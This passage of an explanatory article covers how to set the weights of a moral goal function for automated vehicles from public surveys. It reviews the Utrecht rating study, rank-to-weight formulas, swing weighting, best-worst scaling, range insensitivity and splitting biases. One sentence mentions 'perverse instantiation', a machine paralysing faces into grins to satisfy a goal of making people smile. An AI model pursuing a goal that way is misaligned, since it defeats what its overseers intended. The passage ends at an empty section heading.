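# Setting the weights of a moral goal function from scenario surveys of a diverse population

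## What a moral goal function is and why it needs weights

A moral goal function is a formula that scores each of a machine's possible actions on moral grounds, so that the machine can take the highest-scoring one. Goal functions are common in engineering. Gros (2024), writing about automated vehicles, uses the term for any mathematical criterion of how desirable an outcome or action is, including the loss functions used to train neural networks and the utility functions of economics. A moral goal function differs only in what goes into the score. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) calls it a mathematical description of society's expectations of a vehicle's behaviour.

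The inputs to a moral goal function are moral attributes, the morally relevant features of an action or its outcome, such as physical harm, legality, and how far the injured person was responsible for the danger. Each attribute has levels, the values it can take in a given situation. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, December 2025) uses four levels of physical harm, which are no harm, minor injury, severe injury and fatality. Its levels of legality range from full compliance, through a brief detour into a bus lane, to running a red light. A weight is the number that sets how much a given change in one attribute counts in the total.

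A vehicle cannot rely on traffic rules alone, because obeying them can be more dangerous than breaking them. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) examines two such rules, keeping to the speed limit and staying off the pavement. Human drivers break both now and then for good reasons, and the law allows them discretion through phrases such as "due care" and "reasonable consideration". A machine needs that discretion spelled out. Reed and colleagues found that industry, road safety experts and members of the public disagreed even about these two simple rules. They also doubted that a vehicle could learn the right behaviour from examples, since dangerous situations are rare in driving data and a system trained that way could not justify what it did. That doubt rests on the driving software of 2021, but the case for a formula that a legislature can read and amend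 does not depend on it.

### The additive form

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, give what they call the "simplest approach" to such a function, a weighted sum:

U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is a state of the world, in practice the one the vehicle predicts will follow from an action. Aᵢ(x) is the level of attribute i in that state, for example "minor injury". The function uᵢ turns that level into a score, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. U(x) is the sum (Σ) of weight times score over all the attributes, and the vehicle takes the action with the highest U.

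Take a car that finds an obstacle in its lane, and let harm and legality be the only attributes. Scores run from 0 to 1, higher is better, and the two weights sum to 1. Option A is to brake in the lane, which is entirely legal but leaves some risk of injury: 0.6 on harm, 1.0 on legality. Option B is to mount the pavement at low speed, which is safer and against the rules: 0.9 on harm, 0.2 on legality. (The numbers are invented.)

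| Weight on harm | Weight on legality | Total for A | Total for B | The car picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.76 | B |

If w is the harm weight and 1 − w is the legality weight, the choice flips when 0.6w + 1.0(1 − w) = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), which gives w = 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. B is 0.3 better on harm and 0.8 worse on legality, so it wins when the harm weight is more than about 2.7 times the legality weight.

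If two survey teams reported similar harm weights of 0.7 and 0.8, their cars would do opposite things. How precise a weight needs to be depends on the options. If mounting the pavement were only a trivial offence and B scored 0.9 on legality, B would win at any harm weight above 0.25, so both teams' cars would choose it.

A weight also has meaning only relative to its scale. Suppose the designers add some far worse offences to the bottom of the legality scale, so that mounting the pavement scores 0.6 instead of 0.2. With the old weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B's total rises from 0.69 to 0.81 and the car now chooses B, even though nobody's values have changed. Anyone who uses a weight from one survey in another must use the same levels too.

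The additive form is simple but makes strong assumptions. One is compensation, which means that a large enough gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on any other. At a harm weight of 0.8, a car would accept a score 0.1 worse on harm in exchange for a gain of more than 0.4 on legality. Many people accept this kind of trade when it involves a scratch and driving in a bus lane, but reject it when it involves deaths. Gros, Kester and colleagues also rejected it, at least in part. In their pilot study, physical harm overrode everything else, so they added a rule that applies before the weighted sum. If one option leads to no harm or a minor injury and the other to a severe injury or a death, the vehicle takes the less harmful one, regardless of the other attributes. Otherwise, a weighted sum decides, with one set of weights for critical scenarios, where serious harm is likely, and another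 for non-critical ones. Under this rule, if option A risked a severe injury and option B a minor one, the car would choose B and mount the pavement whatever the legality weight.

The other large assumption is that attributes do not interact. In the sum, the victim's responsibility for the danger counts for the same amount whoever the victim is. But some participants in the study by Gros and colleagues said they cared less about responsibility when the person in the road was a child. To represent this, a weighted sum would need an extra term for the combination of responsibility and age, with its own weight. The number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of attributes, and six attributes already make fifteen pairs. The team left the analysis of interactions to later work.

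The simplest version also assumes that each uᵢ is linear. If the four levels of physical harm are equally spaced on the scale, the step from no harm to a minor injury counts as much as the step from a severe injury to a death. Giving each level its own number easily fixes this, but it leaves more numbers to estimate from the same answers.

### Augmented utilitarianism and its experiencers

The proposal to get these numbers from the public grew out of a worry about much more powerful machines. Nadisha-Marie Aliman of Utrecht University and Leon Kester of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, were concerned with "perverse instantiation", in which a machine reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted. The standard example is a machine told to make people smile that paralyses their faces into a grin. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, traced part of the problem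 to classical utilitarianism, which scores outcomes and ignores how they came about. Their alternative, augmented utilitarianism, scores the whole transition from starting state through action to result, as the people judging it see it.

*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) draws the ingredients of a moral goal function from the psychological theory of dyadic morality. According to this theory, people find an act more immoral the more they see it as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable patient, meaning whoever is on the receiving end. A function that models such judgements therefore needs information on the agent, the action and the patient. Among the traditional schools of ethics, virtue ethics focuses on the agent, deontology on the action and consequentialism on what happens to the patient.

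The name misleads, because augmented utilitarianism does not tell anyone what is right. Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, call it descriptive and non-normative, an empty scaffold that its users fill with their own values. That makes it natural to ask people what their values are, but the route from the theory to a questionnaire is less direct than it looks. In the full version of the 2019 theory, a person's score for an event depends on that person's bodily state, surroundings and memories at the moment of judging. Aliman and Kester conceded that this would not scale, and offered a weighted sum as an approximation:

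U_total = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ · fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

In Aliman and Kester's scheme, each person n spreads weights that sum to 1 over clusters of measurable parameters Cᵢ, and may choose the shape f (linear, concave or convex) in which each one counts. Adding up over everybody gives the function for society. Aliman and Kester compared this to voting. People need not agree on the weights, only on a list of acceptable parameters, a method of adding up and a way to check the result. Dyadic morality does not imply a weighted sum, which was used for convenience. The scheme also allowed a set of representative experts, for instance from the legislature, to stand in for the public.

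Gros's 2024 paper contains the survey proposal itself. Researchers draw up an initial list of attributes, show scenarios to "a diverse sample of the population", and ask participants to rank the attributes, explain their reasoning and add any that are missing. Regulators then check the result against the law. The paper's premise is that a sufficiently large and representative sample will produce a complete list of attributes.

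The people who do the judging are called experiencers, a term whose meaning has changed. In 2019 it meant members of society who evaluate an event by living through a simulation of it, in their heads or in virtual reality. Gros and colleagues (2025) define experiencers as individuals selected to represent society's values and appointed by a "moral authority", typically a legislature or another governing body. The appointing authority therefore now decides whom to ask, which is the theory's hardest practical question. No authority has yet appointed experiencers in the Utrecht work. The group's rating study used 100 people recruited on campus, all under 35.

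### The feedback loop

Aliman and Kester wanted society to revise goal functions on a schedule, because values change and people can be wrong about their own. In 2019 they again made the comparison with elections, which are held at regular intervals on the assumption that opinion does not shift too much in between. By 2022 they had diagrammed the process, which they call a socio-technological feedback loop. A legislature sets the law, the organisation that runs the system encodes its goals within that law, the system acts, and the legislature receives observations of what happened. The system also reports what it would have done under other circumstances, so that auditors and courts can examine those reports.

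Gros and colleagues divide the loop into four parts. Design turns public input, such as survey weights, into rules of behaviour. Governance keeps those rules within legal and moral limits, development builds and verifies the system, and operation runs it on the road and feeds the findings back. For a first round, they plan to show people simulated decisions made with the current weights, explain the reasons, and ask whether the decisions are acceptable. Steady disagreement about responsibility, for example, would suggest that the function needs an interaction term or a new attribute. This was still the next step in December 2025. The dissertation that brings the programme together, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), presents the loop as a foundation for further research.

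Reed and colleagues add that events outside the laboratory could also prompt changes to the function. If vehicles behave in ways the community will not accept, legislators may have to adjust the function or withdraw permission to drive. Countries could also have different functions, and a car would switch functions at the border.

All of this assumes that someone can distinguish a change in values from noise in the answers. If the harm weight is 0.7 in one survey round and 0.8 in the next, the public's values may have changed, or the same people may just have answered differently on another day.

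### Attributes, weights and permission

Talk of "asking the public" runs together three tasks that need different evidence.

Finding the attributes means deciding what belongs on the list. The Utrecht group began with biomedical ethics, reasoning that a car choosing whom to endanger resembles a doctor allocating a scarce medicine. Participants then added environmental harm and energy efficiency. A few thoughtful people may do this as well as a large sample, because one good suggestion is enough to add an attribute.

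Setting the weights means finding out how much each attribute counts relative to the others. Ratings of relevance don't measure this, because someone can call both harm and legality "completely" relevant and still give up a great deal of one for a little of the other. Gros and colleagues describe wᵢ as indicating the "relevance" of an attribute, which makes relevance and weight easy to confuse. In their later paper, they distinguish the two and infer the weights from forced choices between options.

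Measuring a weight does not settle permission, which is whether a machine may lawfully or rightly use it. Age is the standard example. Participants in the choice experiment often called it ethically problematic to favour the young over the old, and Gros and colleagues note that German law prohibits it, yet age clearly influenced the participants' choices. A larger or better sample would give a more precise measure of that influence but would not change the law. In their rating study, Gros and colleagues declined to remove any attribute because "we do not have the legitimacy to decide on this" and the decision belongs to the legislator.

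Reed and colleagues also conclude, by elimination, that the decision should go to elected legislators, who answer to the public. If manufacturers decide, behaviour will vary by brand and may not match what society wants, and the developers they spoke to preferred clear guidance. If owners decide, using a dial with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings that other scholars had proposed, a pedestrian may die because somebody chose the egoistic setting. Philosophers dispute whether a survey gives even a legislator good grounds for a moral rule.

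The weights can be tested for stability and representativeness. They are stable if the same people, shown the same scenarios on another day, give answers that yield the same weights. They are representative if they match, within a stated error, the weights that the whole target population's answers would yield.

In the example of the car and the pavement, small changes are enough to fail either one. If a person's harm weight drifts from 0.7 to 0.8 between two sessions, the car's decision reverses. If four fifths of a population hold a harm weight of 0.7 and one fifth hold 0.8, the average is 0.72 and the car brakes in its lane. But if a survey recruits the smaller group at twice its true share, the average becomes 0.74 and the car mounts the pavement.

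## Surveys that ask people to rate or rank each attribute

The most direct way to learn how much an attribute matters to people is to ask them. Respondents read a description of a situation and rate or rank its attributes. These surveys are cheap, need little statistics, and let people explain their answers. But the ratings and rankings must be converted into weights, and the usual methods give results different enough to change what a car does.

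### The Utrecht rating study

In their 2025 rating study, Gros and colleagues sorted their attributes in two ways. The first, from dyadic morality, divides them into those of the patient, the action and the agent, which here is the car. The second, from biomedical ethics, divides them into utility, cost and fairness. In medicine, these categories cover how badly a patient needs a treatment, what it costs and, on some views, whether the patient brought on the illness. For a car, they cover the harm a pedestrian would suffer, the lost time and damage to the car, and whether the pedestrian was responsible for the danger, for instance by crossing without looking.

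This produced ten attributes, most of them self-explanatory. "Fair innings" is the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain length of life, which favours the young. "Social utility" is a person's usefulness to society, and "lottery" means letting chance decide. The team knew that some of the ten were controversial and included them so that participants could reject them.

The team chose 11 instances to make the attributes concrete: family status, gender, a child, a senior, disability, profession, the legality of the car's action, a lottery, the pedestrian's responsibility, preservation of the car, and delay. Each instance had one critical and one non-critical scenario. In the critical scenario for profession, an empty car approaches a crossing where a cashier and a lawyer of similar appearance are walking. The car cannot stop because of a defective brake wire, so it must choose a path.

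Participants rated the relevance of every attribute in every scenario, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). With 22 scenarios and ten attributes, each person gave about 220 ratings. They also explained their ratings in their own words, and could add an attribute to any scenario and rate it. At the end they could say whether the list of attributes was complete and what it lacked. Each participant received €10. Of the 100 people in this campus sample, 73 were between 18 and 24, which limits how far the average ratings apply to other populations.

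| Attribute | Mean, critical | Mean, non-critical | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 | < 0.001 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 | < 0.001 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 | 0.14 |
| Moral responsibility | 3.11 | 2.89 | 0.28 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 | 0.03 |
| Legality | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.001 |
| Lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 | 0.07 |
| Preservation of the car | 2.01 | 3.80 | < 0.001 |
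| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 | 0.03 |
| Social utility | 1.86 | 1.63 | 0.22 |

Physical harm ranked first in both conditions and social utility ranked last. Preservation of the car moved furthest, from eighth place when lives were at stake to second when they were not. Gros and colleagues count the differences in physical harm, psychological harm, legality and preservation of the car as significant. The differences in fair innings and arrival time would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but not after correcting for ten tests.

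The written reasons are the most useful part of the data because they help explain the scores. Psychological harm ranked second in critical scenarios largely because participants reasoned that the death of someone with a family hurts more people. They wanted to protect disabled pedestrians because such people are less able to get out of the way. A preference for saving children can come from either of these concerns or from fair innings. A survey that varies only the pedestrian's age cannot separate these reasons, but this one could at least score them separately.

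Participants split 51 to 49 on whether the list was complete. The most common complaint was that it ignored the car's surroundings, such as whether a crash would happen in a city centre or on an empty country road. That complaint led to a new attribute, environmental harm, which covers damage to property, nature and animals. Energy efficiency was also added. Neither attribute has an equivalent in medical ethics, and neither has a relevance score because they were added after the ratings.

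### Two weak points in the analysis

Many attributes came up in several scenarios, and Gros and colleagues used the highest scenario average as the attribute's overall score. This suits their aim of finding out whether an attribute is ever relevant, but not comparisons between attributes, because an attribute with more scenarios has more chances of a high score. Perceived vulnerability had the scenarios about a child, a senior, disability and gender, while moral responsibility had only one. The scoring rule may therefore explain part of the 0.44 difference between their scores.

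With about 100 raters, chance alone would put the highest of three equally relevant scenarios only about a tenth of a point above their true average. Real differences between scenarios can add much more. An attribute that averages 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 in three scenarios gets 2.5 under the rule, but it would get 1.5 if it were tested only in the first. Social utility came last even though it had the advantage of several scenarios, which makes that finding firmer. The effect on physical harm is unknown, because none of the 11 instances varies the severity of an injury and the paper does not specify which scenarios count as relevant to physical harm. Everyone rated every attribute in every scenario, and the team has published the data, so anyone could compare the attributes on equal terms.

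The significance test is the other weak point. The team used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than in another and assumes that the groups consist of different people. Here, at least 91 of the 100 participants were in both groups, since 96 rated physical harm in the critical condition and 95 in the non-critical one. A test for paired answers, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, would have fitted the design.

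The mistake of treating the two conditions as separate groups probably did not create any false differences. People who give high ratings in one condition tend to do so in the other, and a paired test removes this variation between people from the noise. The four significant results would therefore very likely remain significant, and some of the others might become significant, so "no significant difference" is a weak conclusion here. For example, the lottery's mean rating differs by 0.36 between conditions, which is about 1.6 standard errors if the groups are separate. If each person's two ratings correlated at 0.5, the same difference would be about 2.3 standard errors, enough for a p-value below 0.05.

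### Why a relevance score is not yet a weight

Gros and colleagues infer from the four differences that the weights of those attributes might have to change with the situation. The ratings do not establish this, because a person with fixed weights could give the same pattern of answers.

Suppose someone always gives harm a weight of 0.8 and legality a weight of 0.2. In a critical scenario, the options differ by 0.9 on harm, which contributes 0.72 to the total. Legality can contribute at most 0.2, so it cannot change the decision, and the person correctly calls it irrelevant. In a non-critical scenario, the options differ by only 0.1 on harm, which contributes 0.08. A difference of 0.5 on legality contributes 0.1, which outweighs harm, so the person now calls legality relevant even though the weights are the same. Legality and preservation of the car may have gained relevance in the non-critical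 scenarios because little else was at stake.

Another problem is that the weights depend on how the scale is numbered. On a scale from 1 to 5, an attribute that everyone considers worthless still scores 1. Participants overwhelmingly said that social status should play no part in the car's decisions, yet dividing each critical mean by the sum of all ten would give social utility 40 percent of the weight of physical harm. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the figure would be 24 percent, and people's opinions don't determine which scale is right.

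Averages also hide disagreement. The lottery's mean of 2.39 in critical scenarios suggests mild interest, but its standard deviation was 1.61, close to the maximum of about 1.9 possible for that mean, so many people must have answered near the two ends of the scale. Some wanted the car to leave the decision to chance, others thought that absurd, and an average weight would suit neither group. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) found in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averages over large groups drift towards equal weights and do not describe how any individual weighs things.

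### From ranks to weights

One way to avoid the arbitrary scale is to keep only the order. If people can say that physical harm matters more than legality but not how much more, a formula can supply the numbers. Decision analysts have used such formulas since the 1970s. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, already called rank-sum weights the standard technique. With N attributes, the one in place i gets

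wᵢ = (N + 1 − i) / (1 + 2 + … + N)

With five attributes, the first gets 5/15, the second 4/15, and so on down to 1/15. The weights fall in equal steps.

F. Hutton Barron proposed rank-order centroid weights in 1992:

wᵢ = (1/N) · (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N)

One way to convert a ranking to weights is to average every set of weights that respects the order. With two attributes, the larger weight lies between 0.5 and 1, so it averages 0.75 and the other averages 0.25. With more attributes, the highest-ranked ones get most of the weight.

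The table shows the results of applying both formulas to the five highest-scoring attributes from the critical scenarios, and of simply dividing each rating by the sum of all five ratings.

| Attribute | Mean rating | Normalised rating | Rank-sum | Rank-order centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
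| Moral responsibility | 3.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The same survey answers can lead the car to different decisions, depending on which formula an engineer uses to turn them into weights. Physical harm counts one and a half times as much as fair innings with normalised ratings, five times as much with rank-sum weights, and more than eleven times as much with rank-order centroid weights. Suppose option A scores 0.5 better on physical harm and option B scores 0.3 better on each of the other four attributes. B's weighted advantage is larger with normalised ratings (0.22 to 0.13) and rank-sum weights (0.20 to 0.17), but A's is larger with rank-order centroid weights (0.23 to 0.16).

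Ranks also turn tiny differences into large ones. Moral responsibility scored only 0.03 higher than fair innings, a small fraction of the sampling error, so surveying another hundred students could easily reverse their order. Rank-sum still gives moral responsibility twice the weight of fair innings, and rank-order centroid gives it more than twice. Anyone using these formulas on survey averages should at least treat near-ties as ties and split the combined weight equally.

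Barron and Barrett compared three formulas for turning a ranking into weights in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996) and found rank-order centroid the most accurate at picking the best option. Researchers usually test such formulas by simulation. A computer draws "true" weights at random, gives each formula only their order, and checks how often the formula leads to the right decision. Danielson and Ekenberg show in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM* (2016) that the result depends heavily on how the computer draws the true weights. If it draws them evenly from all the sets that sum to 1, rank-order centroid has a built-in advantage, because it is the average of all such sets that fit the ranking.

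Danielson and Ekenberg link the choice between rank-order centroid and rank-sum to how people think of importance. Rank-order centroid suits people who divide 100 points among the attributes and so must take points from one to give them to another, while rank-sum is better suited to people who rate each attribute freely. Roberts and Goodwin, in *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models* (2002), likewise found that rank-order centroid fits weights from a fixed total of points but not freely given ratings. The Utrecht participants rated freely, which is a reason to prefer rank-sum if one must use a formula.

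Evidence from real decisions supports the same conclusion. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (2023) tested eight methods against a large collection of weights that people had stated. The sum-reciprocal method, which adds a term that falls in equal steps with rank i to one that falls as 1/i, came closest. For five attributes, it gives the top-ranked one a weight of 0.38 and the bottom-ranked one 0.08. Rank-sum was generally the next closest. The benchmark is imperfect because stated weights have the errors described in the rest of this section.

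Stillwell and Edwards explained why equal weights are a poor substitute for exact ones in decisions, although several psychologists argued in the 1970s that they did nearly as well. Equal weights do well when options that are good on one attribute tend to be good on the others. But a sensible decision-maker first discards every option that another beats or equals on every attribute, and the remaining options usually involve trade-offs. In a simulation by their colleague David Seaver, with 1,000 options and five attributes, totals from equal weights correlated at 0.75 with totals from the true weights. Among the 100 options that remained after the discarding, the correlation fell to 0.51. For those same 100 options, totals from weights that had the right order and fell in equal steps correlated at 0.96 with the true totals.

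A car in an emergency faces this kind of reduced set, since it doesn't need a goal function to reject a manoeuvre that is both more dangerous and less legal than another. Ranking the attributes in the right order therefore brings much of the benefit, but not all of it, as the choice between options A and B shows.

### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, people give the weights directly, but each weight refers to a definite change in an attribute. Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards described the method in 1986, and Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, made it part of a simple procedure for general use. It relies on the definition of a weight in a weighted sum as the value of moving an attribute from the bottom of its scale to the top. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives this definition and notes that it applies whichever method produces the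 weight.

For a car, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Participants imagine the worst case on every attribute: somebody dies, the car runs a red light, and it arrives twenty minutes late.
2. They choose the one attribute they would most like to move to its best level. Most would presumably choose the death, and that change gets 100 points.
3. They choose the next change and rate it against the first. If obeying the red light is worth a tenth as much as preventing the death, it gets 10 points.
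4. They do the same for the remaining attributes. Arriving on time might get 2 points.
5. The analyst divides each score by the total: wᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ.

With these invented numbers, the weights are 0.89 for harm, 0.09 for legality and 0.02 for punctuality. If the worst injury in the survey were a bruise, the same person might choose obeying the red light first, and the harm weight would then be far below 0.89. A question about the "relevance of physical harm" does not distinguish between these two cases.

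Edwards and Barron also offered a shorter version in which people only rank the changes, and the rank-order centroid formula converts the ranks into weights. The formula works better here than on relevance scores, because these ranks at least refer to changes of known size.

Swing weighting is harder for participants. They must imagine an event they would never choose and compare unlike things, and some will refuse to equate running a red light with any fraction of a life. A refusal suggests that a weighted sum is the wrong form for that person's values.

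### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling is another alternative to rating. Participants see a few attributes at a time and pick the most and the least important, so they can't call everything important. Jordan Louviere developed the method in the late 1980s, and Adam Finn and Louviere published an early application, on public concern about food safety, in 1992.

Ten attributes fit neatly into 15 sets of four, arranged so that each attribute appears six times and meets every other attribute twice. The simplest score for attribute i is

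scoreᵢ = (Bᵢ − Wᵢ) / nᵢ

where Bᵢ is the number of times the participant picked it as most important, Wᵢ the number of times as least important, and nᵢ the number of appearances. It runs from −1 to 1. Someone who picks social utility as least important five times out of six, and never as most important, gives it −0.83.

A statistical model can extract more. It gives each attribute a strength u and assumes that the probability of picking i as most and j as least important in a set is

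P(i, j) = e^(uᵢ − uⱼ) / Σ e^(uₖ − uₗ)

with the sum running over all possible pairs of different attributes k and l in the set. Analysts often convert the strengths into positive shares that sum to 1, by dividing e^(uᵢ) by the sum of e^(uⱼ) over all the attributes.

Those shares measure how likely an attribute is to be chosen as more important than the others, which is different from its weight. If everyone ranks physical harm slightly above psychological harm, they will choose it every time the two are compared, and its share will be very large. The shares therefore mix how consistently people agree with how much they care. Participants also judge names such as "legality" without knowing whether the breach is driving in a bus lane or running a red light. Researchers can fix this vagueness by asking participants to choose among specific changes, such as "a minor injury instead of a severe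 one". This combines the easy task of best-worst scaling with the definite meaning of swing weighting.

### Range insensitivity

Pöyhönen illustrates the problem with rating attributes by name alone. A job-seeker may sincerely say that salary matters most, yet would not take a worse job for ten Finnish marks more. The statement is true in general but useless for this decision, because the salaries hardly differ.

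In a weighted sum, an attribute's weight must be proportional to the range its scale covers. If the range shrinks from R to r, the analyst should multiply the weight by r/R and then rescale all the weights to sum to 1. Suppose one survey covers injuries from none to fatal and finds weights of 0.8 for harm and 0.2 for legality. A second survey covers only injuries from none to minor, which make up a tenth of the first scale. Harm's weight should drop to 0.08 while legality's stays at 0.2, giving 0.29 and 0.71 after rescaling. But people who simply state how important harm is will give much the same answer in both surveys, a pattern called range insensitivity.

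Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, varied the range of the options in two experiments and found that stated importance barely changed. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured this adjustment with an index that equals 1 when people adjust their weights fully to the range and 0 when they do not adjust them at all. Their participants averaged 0.34, according to a review by Monat (2009), *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*.

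How much weights reflect an attribute's range depends heavily on how people are asked for them. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Direct ratings of importance were insensitive to range. Swing weights and weights from trade-offs, in which people state how much of one attribute they would give up for another, changed with range, but less than they should have. Monat puts Fischer's index at 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer argued that the more a method makes people compare changes across attributes, the more attention they pay to range.

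People who ignore the range on the page may be relying on one they already had in mind, rather than being careless. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested that their participants did this and saw no reason to revise their values because the options had changed. Beattie and Baron found something similar in 1991. Range had no effect on weights in five of their six experiments, but it had a substantial effect in the sixth, where the attributes had made-up scales that participants could not connect to anything they knew. If people supply their own range, a survey could in principle use it, but von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on such an "intuitive range" were no better than the others.

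The unstated range is a serious problem for a moral goal function. When a Utrecht participant rated physical harm in a non-critical scenario, they may have been rating the small risk in that scenario or physical harm in general. The averages hint that participants rated physical harm in general, because it still scored 3.91 when serious injury was unlikely, 85 percent of its score when lives were at stake.

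Partly correcting the weights may not be enough, as Monat shows with three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car is clearly the best in fuel economy, performance and style. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and the analyst scores the prices from 0 to 10, so the $200 range covers the whole scale. The cheapest car then wins easily. If the buyer adjusts the weights with an index of 0.62, about what Fischer found for swing weights, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

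Monat proposes that people still state how important each attribute is to them, but on a scale that runs from the worst to the best value they would consider, instead of the worst to the best on offer. When 42 graduate students and staff tried both this method and swing weighting on a similar set of cars, 14 percent of the swing-weight results ranked the cheapest car above a better one that cost slightly more. None of the results from Monat's method did, and two thirds of the participants preferred stating importance to swing weighting. Monat deliberately chose cases in which swing weighting was likely to fail, so the experiment does not show which method is better overall.

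A fixed scale suits a car, which needs one function for every situation. But Monat let each person choose the ends, and the "worst price" varied from $22,000 to $60,000. Two people who both give price a weight of 0.7 on different scales do not agree, and averaging their weights would be meaningless. A public survey has to set the same ends for everyone, such as "no injury" and "death", and show them with every question. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, review the older experiments and report that showing the ranges and training the participants each reduce the error. A survey could combine fixed ends with swing questions. Monat objects that this corrects for range twice, but it does not if the questions and the formula use the same ends.

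### The splitting effect

How the survey's designer divides up the attributes can distort the weights. If the designer splits one attribute into two, the pair usually receives more weight than the single attribute did. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight the same three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight under several ways of asking for weights. Weber and colleagues thought that spelling out an objective makes it more prominent and easier to bring to mind.

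With free ratings, splitting an attribute into more lines raises its total weight by arithmetic alone, because each line adds its own points. In the Utrecht list, harm to the patient is split into physical harm, psychological harm and perceived vulnerability, which together hold 41 percent of all the points in the critical scenarios. If a single line called "harm" replaced them, with physical harm's score of 4.61, that line would hold 21 percent. Adding environmental harm to the original three, with a score of 3, would raise the group's share from 41 to 47 percent. The number of lines came from the team's classification and from medical ethics, and nobody asked participants whether harm should count for two fifths of the total.

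Rank formulas also give an attribute more total weight when it is split in two. If harm ranks first of three attributes, rank-sum gives it a weight of 0.50. If the survey splits harm into two attributes that rank first and second of four, they get 0.70 together. With rank-order centroid, the total rises from 0.61 to 0.79. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found that weights based only on rank easily lead to biases of this kind.

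They also criticised the early experiments for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen followed this up in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) and found that splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. They attributed this to people giving numbers that mostly express an order of importance and only partly its strength, and to the analyst then rescaling those numbers to total 1. This would also explain range insensitivity, since an order of importance need not change when a range does.

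Jacobi and Hobbs built a model to undo the damage in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007). They assume that people start from equal weights and then move towards their real values, but stop too soon. A simple version is

stated weight = (1 − a) · (1/n) + a · real weight

where n is the number of attributes and a is how far people adjust, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Suppose harm's real weight is 0.5 and a is 0.6. On a list of three attributes, people state 0.43 for harm. If the list divides harm in two, making four attributes, the two halves add up to 0.50, and if it divides harm in three, the parts add up to 0.54. An analyst who shows different people different versions of the list can estimate a from the gap and work back to the real weight. That requires the same degree of adjustment across versions, which is a strong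 assumption.

Training people to avoid the effect has had mixed results. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. Most of the university students avoided the effect, but nearly all of the local residents showed it, and the total weight of a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of attributes in it. A pilot study on campus could therefore wrongly suggest that a short explanation will prevent the effect in a survey of the public.

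Another remedy is to weight the groups first and then divide each group's weight among its members, so that listing more attributes in a group does not raise its total weight. Some analysts hide the members until people have weighted the groups. But this method can give an attribute more weight just because its group has few members. In the Utrecht classification, arrival time is the only attribute in its group, while harm has four after the revision. If someone gives harm 0.6 and timeliness 0.2, and then divides harm equally, arrival time gets 0.20 and physical harm gets 0.15. Marttunen and colleagues found signs of this problem when they analysed 61 real environmental and energy decisions, where weights from group-first methods seemed to depend on how many members each group had. They found no evidence that people tend to give every attribute the same weight, as one might expect if people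 start from equal weights.

Attributes can also overlap. Traffic law exists largely to prevent injuries, so a person who rates legality as relevant may be thinking of safety, and the function then counts safety twice. Marttunen and colleagues describe an experiment on pollution control in which participants gave too much weight to the level of emissions relative to the illness that emissions cause. A survey can reduce double counting by stating the injury risk of each option separately, so that legality represents only respect for the rules.

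Any way of dividing attributes into a list can affect their weights, so a careful survey would give random halves of its sample differently divided lists and report how much the weights differ. It could also derive weights from judgements of whole options instead of asking about attributes one by one. Weber and colleagues found that splitting attributes had somewhat less influence on weights derived this way, and Gros and colleagues used this method to estimate weights for their car.

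## Experiments that infer weights from forced choices

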